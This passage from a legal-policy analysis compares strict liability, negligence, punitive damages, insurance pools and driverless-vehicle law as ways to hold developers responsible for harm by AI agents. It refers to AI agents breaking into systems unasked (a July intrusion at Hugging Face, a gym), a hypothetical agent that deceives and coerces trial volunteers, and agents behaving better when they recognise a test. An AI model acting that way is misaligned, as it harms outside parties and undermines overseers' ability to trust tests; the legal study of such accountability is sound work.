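Gabriel Weil thinks that courts consider too little of a defendant's conduct when they decide negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands. A developer that followed best practice would then escape liability even if its engineers knew that best practice was not good enough.

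Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find that a decision to release a product was negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

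This answers Weil only in extreme cases. Unlike a drug that nobody should take, an agent might help millions of people and only occasionally break into a computer. A jury would probably find it reasonable to release such an agent, and the victims of its break-ins would get no compensation.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. He adds that it gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, whereas negligence law requires only established ones. Responding to the July intrusion, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, supports strict liability on the grounds that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

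In an interview reported by Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Anat Lior compares AI to a tiger and supports strict liability for now, because it is so hard to foresee how AI will fail or to trace what caused a failure. Lior thinks negligence will make more sense once developers have found safety measures equivalent to seat belts and airbags.

Aviation has already gone through this kind of change. The second *Restatement* made aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, on the view that flying was not yet safe enough for ordinary negligence rules. Many courts have since disagreed. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane ran out of fuel and crashed onto a garage in Seattle, and Washington's Supreme Court required the garage's owner to prove negligence.

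### Making near misses expensive

Strict liability does little about a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

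In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. The drug harms 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 people harmed would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

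As Weil acknowledges, existing law makes such an award difficult. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and here the ratio is 200 to 1. Under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), juries also may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk from the catastrophe is outside it. The best precedent for Weil is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more.

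A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If the probability was really 0.02%, the punitive damages should total $200 million, and if it was 2%, they should total $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate, and must do it before they have seen how the system fails.

The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there were ten. Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small incidents without making a large one any less likely. Replying to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this danger and says the damages should depend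 heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

The July intrusion looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. The agents were looking for test material, but they could have used the same abilities to do far more damage in a hospital's systems. Under Weil's proposal, OpenAI could owe much more than Hugging Face's repair costs if Hugging Face had a valid claim.

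### Sellers and the boundaries of danger

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would hold developers strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities, because they have generally refused to impose that liability on companies that sell dangerous products. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, Oregon's Supreme Court declined to treat the marketing of handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger came from people misusing them.

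That reasoning applies well to a developer whose customer deliberately uses a model to attack someone. It applies much less well to the booking assistant, because a customer who asks for a spin class has not misused anything. It doesn't help OpenAI at all with what happened in July, because the company was running the agents itself.

A rule about dangerous capabilities would also need a threshold for which capabilities count as dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack a power grid on its own with one that can find flaws in sophisticated code and another that can find them only in simple code. These models differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to do. A court would therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable, as it does in a negligence case.

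Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, similarly objects to strict liability for all AI because a treadmill that uses AI is less dangerous than a demolition robot. Henderson also argues that no theory of tort law justifies a separate set of rules for harm done by AI. Abraham and Sharkey would likewise use different rules for different applications.

Whether an agent counts as dangerous in general matters less if the rule depends on what the agent did. For example, a legislature could make companies strictly liable when their agents break into computers without anyone asking them to. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully drafted rule for clear malfunctions would avoid most of these objections, but thinks negligence law could achieve much the same result by letting juries infer carelessness. Negligence law would also give a developer some reason to limit the size of a catastrophe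 even if liability for a smaller one would still bankrupt it, because its precautions might save it from liability altogether.

### Benefits that go to other people

Weil says that strict liability would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the benefits. That is true if the developer collects the benefits, for example through its prices. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers of general-purpose models often don't collect those benefits.

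Suppose a developer is deciding whether its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Answering would earn the developer $20 million and give the public another $60 million in better health, but a few people would misuse the answers to harm themselves, causing $30 million in harm. Answering is worthwhile for society, but under strict liability for all the harm, the developer would lose $10 million, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it could answer without being liable as long as a court agreed that answering was reasonable.

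Ramakrishnan quotes a reply from Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law at Harvard. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell argues that if an activity benefits other people, the government should subsidise it and keep strict liability. The developer would then take account of both the harm and the good. Weil agrees, and points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars on subsidies for AI.

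Ramakrishnan answers that the subsidy would have to be extremely precise. Suppose the government gave the developer $60 million for the model as a whole. The developer would still save $10 million by refusing the questions about medicine, so it would take the money and refuse. The subsidy would work only if the developer had to give the useful answers to receive it. An agency would need to set such payments for thousands of uses, many of which nobody has thought of yet. Until an agency does this, Ramakrishnan argues, courts have good reason to avoid strict liability for activities that mostly benefit other people.

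This seems right for information and for tools that users may misuse. It is much less persuasive for break-ins that no user wanted, because the public gains little from agents hacking gyms. Even for break-ins, though, strict liability could lead a developer to stop its agents from doing legitimate security work if it couldn't reliably tell that work from an attack.

### Schemes that replace lawsuits

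Early in the twentieth century, American states began replacing lawsuits over workplace injuries with workers' compensation. Injured workers receive fixed benefits without proving fault, and in return they generally can't sue their employers. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Kyle Logue proposed a similar federal scheme for physical injuries caused by AI. Manufacturers and deployers would pay according to a schedule, and an agency would decide the claims.

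The argument for the scheme depends on three conditions. First, the company must be able to reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else, and having to pay for accidents must lead it to do so. Second, consumers must have little reason to protect themselves, which Logue thinks is true partly because health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products. Third, the remaining accidents must be insurable, which requires them to be largely independent of one another.

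Logue thinks driverless cars, medical AI and robots meet these conditions, but financial advice does not, because a market crash hurts everyone's investments at once. An adviser that had to insure its customers against crashes would be guaranteeing results it couldn't control. For financial AI, Logue would rely on existing duties of care and loyalty, with strict liability only for failures to carry out a transaction properly.

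Break-ins by software agents would probably fail the insurance condition too. Thousands of businesses may run copies of the same model, so one flaw could cause thousands of claims in the same week. Most break-ins also cause no physical injury, so neither Hugging Face nor the gym could use Logue's scheme.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with accidents too large for one company to pay for. Nuclear companies had told Congress they would leave the industry without a limit on their liability. The original limit was arbitrary. Henson reports that Congress chose a figure that would not frighten "the country or the Congress to death".

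Under the Act, each nuclear operator buys private insurance, which Henson puts at $500 million per reactor. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to a fixed amount, which Henson gives as $131 million per reactor, making more than $13 billion available in total. The amounts rise with inflation. If the total is not enough, Congress decides what to do. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators must waive their defences, so victims have to prove only causation and loss. The operator pays even if a supplier was at fault.

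The arrangement can get money to victims quickly. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. The total liability was $71 million, and Henson reports that no accident has yet exhausted the first layer of insurance.

Henson would combine a similar two-layer system with strict liability for AI. Pooling would be harder, though, because there are far fewer leading AI laboratories than nuclear reactors. If five laboratories each contributed $131 million, the second layer would contain only $655 million. The laboratories could afford much larger contributions, but one might object to paying for its competitors' accidents, especially if it had spent more on safety than they had.

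Weil rejects the model because a developer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. A cap may be reasonable for nuclear plants, which engineers know how to make safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Weil would instead require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their systems' capabilities are. Developers could not deploy a system unless they found an insurer or showed that they had enough capital of their own. Henson's guaranteed fund would leave victims better off after a disaster, but Weil's approach gives developers more reason to prevent one.

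### Whether courts will act on their own

Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, and his forecast looks sound. The third *Restatement* excludes activities in common usage, and judges have been reluctant to hold sellers strictly liable for what their customers do. Douglas also describes a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions in which AI played a part in the arguments. It found that the courts had mostly applied existing doctrines instead of creating special rules for AI.

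A court might still make an exception for something as unusual as the July tests, particularly if agents had injured someone. Legislatures would probably have to make the change for ordinary commercial agents, and some are considering it. Weil would prefer legislation anyway, because courts may take years to settle the rule, and developers need to know it before deciding what to release.

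## How road law allocates violations by driverless vehicles

Legislatures have already had to choose who is responsible when a driverless car breaks traffic law. The choice was easier because most traffic offences require no guilty mind. To fine someone for running a red light, the police need only show that the light was red and who was driving. When nobody is driving, lawmakers have to hold somebody else responsible for the offence, and they have often decided separately who pays for a crash.

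| Place | Who answers for a traffic violation | Who pays for a crash | Whether anyone must prove fault | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The owner or, for a commercial driverless service, the company holding the state's authorisation | Whoever is liable under ordinary civil law, usually through insurance | Not for most citations; a crash victim must usually prove negligence or a defect | Authorisation enforced since 28 May 2026 |
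| Arizona | The company that filed a required statement with the state | As in Texas | As in Texas | In force since 2021 |
| California | The manufacturer, which receives a notice but no fine | As in Texas | Not for a notice; for a crash, as in Texas | Notices since 1 July 2026 |
| Great Britain | An authorised company or licensed operator | The insurer, which can then recover from whoever was to blame | Not by the victim | Insurance rule in force; most of the rest due in the second half of 2027 |
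| Germany | The keeper, supervisor or manufacturer, but only for breaching its own duties | The keeper, through compulsory insurance | Not for a crash; yes for a fine | In force since July 2021 |

### The safety driver in Tempe

Early test cars had an employee behind the wheel, who was an obvious defendant. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Coren (2018) wrote in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* that this happened "despite the presence of a safety driver". The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone.

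The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when the software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

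Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez was careless but had no say over the braking, the software or the size of the crew. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. A company that runs software agents could create one cheaply by having a junior employee approve every step.

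### Texas and Arizona name a company

In Texas, the driving system is legally the operator of the car whenever it is engaged. But the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* sends any citation to the car's owner or, if the car runs under a state authorisation, to the company holding that authorisation. The Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles* allows a car to drive without a human only after someone files a statement acknowledging that they may receive the citation if the car breaks traffic law.

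Police don't always use this power. In June 2024 an officer in Phoenix stopped a car belonging to the robotaxi company Waymo after it drove into oncoming lanes. According to the dispatch record, the officer could not issue a citation to a computer, but the officer could have cited Waymo.

Neither statute sets out who compensates the victims of a crash, so victims must rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. Both states require insurance, and a Texas robotaxi needs the same cover as a ride-hailing driver.

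A change of wording in Texas law could complicate these civil cases. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the 2017 law describes the system's owner as the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic law. The new law makes the system the operator, "including" for that purpose. A defendant might argue that the system is therefore the operator in a civil case too, which would leave the victim suing something that has no money. A court would probably reject this argument, since nothing in the law suggests that legislators meant to take away anyone's compensation.

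A company also needs authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a driver. It must state, among other things, that its cars carry a recording device, can obey traffic law and can stop safely if the system fails. The department does not test the cars, and it must approve the application if the paperwork is in order. Operating without authorisation is a crime, and each day is a separate offence. The Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) adds that the public can now complain to the department about unsafe cars, while the police still enforce traffic law on the road.

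### California's notices of noncompliance

Until this year, California's police had no way to penalise a driverless car for a moving violation. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* mentions that police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and let it go, saying their citation books had no box for "robot". Driverless cars could still get parking tickets, because those go to the car's registered owner. The Washington Post counted 589 parking tickets for Waymo in San Francisco in 2024, worth about $65,000.

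California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024. Since 1 July 2026, it has allowed an officer who sees an apparent moving violation to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which is not a ticket. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative. The company must send it to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving put people at risk, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

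A ticket normally leads to a fine, and a driver who gets enough tickets loses their licence. A notice instead leads to an investigation. The DMV decides what the company must fix and can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit if it doesn't, according to The Washington Times (2026). The notice itself carries no fine, as Wheelfront points out, though a company can lose its permit just for sending it in late. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the DMV can also send manufacturers its own notices after an incident.

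Critics wanted fines, but a large company could treat a few hundred dollars each time one of its cars ran a red light as an operating expense, and it can't treat the loss of its permit that way. The notice is weak against isolated violations, because the DMV is unlikely to shut down a robotaxi service over one illegal U-turn. In that case, the company may only have to do some paperwork.

California also requires more than Texas does before a company can start. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. They must then submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

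Driving 50,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operated had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, which reports on research by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). At that rate, a car as safe as a human would have about an 82% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash, and a car that crashed three times as often would still have a 54% chance. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case.

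### Britain protects the user and makes the insurer pay first

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals directly with the problem in Tempe. When an authorised car is driving itself, the "user-in-charge", the person in a position to take the controls, commits no offence through the way it drives, even if they aren't watching the road. They lose this protection if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time, and they remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

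An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or the software developer, takes responsibility instead. If the car needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has duties too. Under the Act, a car commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence if a person were driving. The government can then fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government doesn't have to show that anyone at the company was careless.

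Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays for injuries and most property damage, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the software was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who was legally to blame, including the manufacturer. If this leads to a court dispute about the software, the insurer and its experts have to argue the case instead of the victim. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly at fault, and may refuse to pay an owner who altered the software or ignored a safety-critical update.

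Little of this law has been applied to a real accident. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) confirms that the 2018 Act is in force, but another law firm, CMS, does not expect the authorisation system for self-driving vehicles until the second half of 2027. The 2024 Act requires principles that hold these vehicles to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and the UK government asked for views on a draft in June in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect sooner, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*.

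The UK government is also restricting how companies may describe their cars, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. That could matter in cases like *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the plaintiffs relied partly on the name "Autopilot".

### Germany's strict keeper

German law has made the keeper of a car strictly liable for crashes since 1909. The keeper is whoever runs the car on their own account, usually the owner. They must compensate people whom the car injures or whose property it damages, and in most cases the only defence is force majeure, such as a landslide. Germany kept this rule when it allowed driverless cars in 2021. For autonomous cars, the law caps liability at €10 million per accident for death and injury and €2 million for property damage, twice the usual limits.

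Each car also needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the car all the time. A victim who sues the supervisor personally has to prove fault. Victims seldom have a reason to sue the supervisor, because the keeper is liable anyway and the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor. The keeper must store data such as the car's position and the times when the system was in use, and give it to the federal motor authority on request.

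German traffic fines require intent or negligence by somebody. If an empty car runs a red light even though the keeper, the supervisor and the manufacturer have all met their duties, there may be nobody to fine. Germany thus applies strict liability to crashes but requires fault for violations, while Texas does nearly the reverse. The German approach looks better for injured pedestrians, but it would do little about an agent that breaks into computers without causing much damage.

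### Punishing Cruise for a false report

Regulators in all these places depend on information that the company holds. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal safety regulator.

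Cruise lost its California permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty for reporting failures. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case, so the company could avoid a conviction by complying with the agreement.

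Cruise's criminal fine was for its report, not for the dragging. Nobody at Cruise had intended the dragging, and a prosecutor would have struggled to connect it to anyone's guilty mind. But employees knew about it when the company filed its report. If a software developer concealed a break-in by its agents, its employees would likewise know about the break-in. A duty to report incidents truthfully therefore gives prosecutors a human decision to examine, even when the agent acted alone.

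Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information relevant to safety, unless it can prove due diligence. Managers can also be guilty in some circumstances. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years if the offence is connected to a death or serious injury.

### School buses and construction zones

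American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. Austin's school district counted 19 times in the autumn of 2025 when Waymo's cars illegally passed its buses. At least five of these violations happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. In December Waymo issued a recall that updated the software in 3,067 cars. The district reported further violations after that, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

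The maximum fine in Texas for a first offence of illegally passing a school bus is $1,250, so 19 such fines would come to $23,750, a negligible sum for Waymo. A person who committed the same 19 violations would probably lose their licence. But Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, roughly as far as 20,000 Americans drive in a year. Ordinary licence points would take the whole fleet off the road almost immediately if a state counted it as one driver, but if the state counted each car separately, hardly any car would ever collect enough points to matter, even though they all run the same software.

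A recall fits a fleet better. Under US federal law, a manufacturer must recall vehicles with a safety defect whether or not it was careless, and the remedy goes to every car with the defect. The remedy may not work the first time, as happened in the case of the buses in Austin.

Waymo had similar trouble on freeways. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes 13 incidents involving closed construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 and recalled about 4,000 cars, its sixth recall. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company began returning in late July.

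In November, three Waymo cars drove into another closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that a Waymo also seemed to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back all the cars behind them. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The order covers both testing and passenger service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

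The DMV imposed the ban because it found that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That is a finding about risk, so the department did not have to wait for an injury or show that Waymo's engineers had been careless. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the other states too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*).

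Texas would probably have moved more slowly. Its department must find that a car is unsafe and that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It must then give the company a reasonable period to correct the problem before imposing a restriction. The company can ask for a hearing, and if it doesn't get one within 60 days, the restriction lapses. These protections make it harder for an official to close a business on suspicion alone, but the cars can keep driving into construction zones until a restriction is imposed.

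### Waymo's safety record

Despite these episodes, Waymo reports that its driverless cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77) and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. The human figure for injury crashes is adjusted upward because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

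Outside researchers have also found a large difference. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68% fewer per mile. Over nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo was not driving on freeways during the study, and that robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure.

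None of this answers the DMV's complaint. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways as well, so neither comparison shows how safe its cars are on freeways. Both comparisons also count crashes, not violations, so a car that passes a stopped school bus doesn't affect the results unless it crashes. A comparison of violations per mile would be useful, but police see only a small fraction of the violations human drivers commit.

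A good crash record is still a reason not to take driverless cars off the road altogether, because their passengers would mostly switch to cars with human drivers. Restricting them to the streets where they have done well, as California did, seems a sensible compromise.

### What carries over to software agents

Naming one responsible company would help the victims of software agents at least as much as it helps the police in Texas. If a booking assistant damages a gym's system, the gym may not know whether to blame the developer, the booking company or the customer. If a statute named the booking company, the gym could pursue that company and leave it to recover the money from the developer. Such a rule is unnecessary for the July intrusion, because OpenAI was both developer and operator.

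The victim still has to find out whose agent it was. A car has a number plate, which leads to an owner. Hugging Face had no equivalent, and only learned whose agents had broken in because OpenAI investigated its own systems. Registering companies that run powerful agents is feasible, but registering every agent is much harder because an operator can start hundreds in a minute and shut them down an hour later. Someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home may never register.

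Prior authorisation would also work fairly well for the largest AI developers. California's permits are a better model than a rule that applies only to products on sale, because they also cover testing. If OpenAI had needed a permit to run hacking agents with their safeguards off, an official could have suspended the permit after the takeover of 5 July without first proving negligence, just as the DMV restricted Waymo.

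Tests can also reveal more about software than 50,000 miles of driving reveal about a car. Break-ins as rare as Anthropic's show up only over many thousands of runs, but a developer can do that many without wearing out a vehicle. However, a regulator can limit a robotaxi to certain streets and conditions, whereas nobody can list everything users will ask a general-purpose agent to do. An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test.

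Recording requirements should be easier to meet for agents than for cars, since most agents already produce detailed logs. A statute could require companies to keep these logs and, as in Germany, give them to a regulator on request. Offences like Britain's for giving false safety information would complement this requirement, because a company could otherwise choose which logs to show.

Road law also depends on a fairly short, fixed code. A red light means the same thing to everyone, and an officer at the kerb can see a car run it. A software agent, by contrast, may have to deal with privacy, consumer and computer-crime law in several countries during one task. Judges can disagree about who accessed a website, as they did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, and some victims never notice that an agent has been in their systems. A notice like California's would work for clear violations, such as using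 stolen credentials, but for many others the agency issuing it would first have to decide what the law requires.

Compulsory insurance is even harder to copy for software agents. Motor insurers have about a century of accident data, whereas insurers of agents have very little and would face many claims at once if a widely used model had a flaw. Driverless fleets share some of this problem because every car can have the same software fault, but a fault in how cars respond to school buses causes a violation only when a car encounters one. The British insurance rule also covers only injury and property damage. If Parliament extended it to software agents without changing that, the insurer of a company in OpenAI's position might pay for the victim's damaged machines, but probably not for the forensic specialists the victim hired.

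## Predicting what a developer does before release

A developer decides how much to test an agent long before any court hears about a violation, so the standard of liability affects that decision through what the developer expects to pay later. Economists usually analyze this effect with a model from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In the model, a party that might cause harm chooses the level of care that minimizes its own expected costs, including liability. The best level for society minimizes the combined cost of precautions and expected harm, regardless of who pays. A liability rule works well if it leads the party to choose that level.

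Suppose an agent might break into a payment network and cause $100 million of harm. The developer can reduce the chance of this by spending more on testing each year.

| Spending on testing | Yearly chance of the break-in | Expected harm | Testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| $2m | 5% | $5m | $7m |
| $4m | 1% | $1m | $5m |
| $8m | 0.5% | $0.5m | $8.5m |

Spending $4 million is best for society. Raising spending from $2 million to $4 million costs $2 million and prevents $4 million of expected harm, while raising it to $8 million costs another $4 million and prevents only $0.5 million more. The Hand formula for negligence makes the same kind of comparison.

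Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the testing and the harm, so its expected costs are those in the last column, and it spends $4 million to minimize them. Under negligence, if courts require $4 million of testing, a developer that spends this much is not liable for the harm. If it spent only $2 million, it would be liable, and its expected cost would be $7 million. It therefore spends $4 million under either standard. The remaining $1 million of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

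This result depends on courts setting the right standard, victims tracing every break-in to the developer, and the developer being able to pay. Shavell also ignores legal costs and assumes that companies care only about average costs, not risk.

### When the developer can't pay

A company with $45 million loses the same amount whether it owes $45 million or $100 million. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages it might owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that such a company tends to take too little care, especially under strict liability. These are the expected costs for a developer that can pay only $45 million:

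| Spending on testing | Cost under strict liability | Cost under negligence with a $4m standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5m | $4.5m |
| $2m | $4.25m | $4.25m |
| $4m | $4.45m | $4m |
| $8m | $8.225m | $8m |

Under strict liability, the developer now spends $2 million, which leaves a 5% chance of the break-in instead of 1%. Under negligence, it still spends $4 million, because meeting the standard frees it from liability.

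In this example, negligence has an advantage over strict liability only in a fairly narrow range, when the developer has between $40 million and $50 million. A developer with less does no testing under either standard, and one with more spends $4 million on testing under either.

Ramakrishnan uses the same argument to defend negligence liability for catastrophes. The example is a developer that has $5 billion and might cause $200 billion of harm. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk of that harm, advanced ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1%. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to go beyond the basic precautions.

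The arithmetic only partly supports this. Under strict liability, the basic precautions are cheapest for the developer, at $60 million including the 1% chance of losing everything. If courts required the advanced precautions, the developer would adopt them, because they would cost it $50 million instead of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive ones, it would have to spend an extra $190 million to avoid $50 million of expected payments, so it would take only the basic ones. The comprehensive precautions are by far the best for society, because they reduce expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million. Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule deals adequately with harm on this scale.

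The way courts treat causation can also remove negligence's advantage. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that a careless company may owe nothing for accidents that would have happened even if it had been careful. In the first example, $4 million of testing still leaves a 1% risk, so a developer that spends $2 million is liable only for the other four percentage points of risk. Its expected cost is $3.8 million ($2 million plus 4% of $45 million), which is less than the $4 million cost of complying. It therefore spends $2 million, as it would under strict liability.

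But this happens only if courts can tell which break-ins better testing would have prevented. If they can't, every victim can argue that carelessness probably caused theirs, since it causes four out of five break-ins. The developer then has to pay for all of them, so complying is cheaper again.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than fault-based liability, the reverse of the usual ranking. Testing effectively costs less for a company that might go bankrupt, because victims could otherwise have collected the money spent on it. This discount is worth more under strict liability because the company is liable more often. In the example, the effect is too small to change the developer's choice.

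A developer may also take more risks after it has caused a disaster. If it expects the resulting judgment to bankrupt it, it has little left to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that the developer might then race to build a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

One remedy Shavell considers is to require insurance. A company with $45 million has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, because more than half the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the insurer can check the testing, it might charge $1 million when the developer spends $4 million on testing and $5 million when it spends $2 million. The developer would then spend $4 million. If the insurer can't check, a fully insured developer gains nothing from testing and does none, so the insurer has to charge $10 million. Compulsory insurance could therefore make agents more dangerous unless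 insurers learn to evaluate how developers test them.

Another remedy is to let only companies with enough assets release such agents. That would exclude a small developer that could pay $1 million a year for the expected harm but not $100 million at once. Legislators could also make a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which would stop a rich developer from avoiding damages by running its riskiest tests through a subsidiary with no money. Criminal penalties may deter executives when damages don't, because an executive willing to risk the company's money may be less willing to risk prison.

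### When nobody traces the violation

Suppose the developer can pay in full, but victims trace only 45% of break-ins to it. The expected damages for each break-in are again $45 million, so the developer makes the same choices as the company that had only $45 million. It spends $2 million on testing under strict liability and $4 million under negligence. If the developer also has only $45 million, the expected damages fall to about $20 million and it does no testing under either standard.

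A 45% chance of being traced may be optimistic for software agents, since even Hugging Face couldn't work out whose agents had broken in.

Courts can correct for untraced violations by raising the damages. If a developer had to pay about $222 million for each break-in traced to it, its expected payment per break-in would return to $100 million. But higher damages have no effect on a company that can't pay the original amount.

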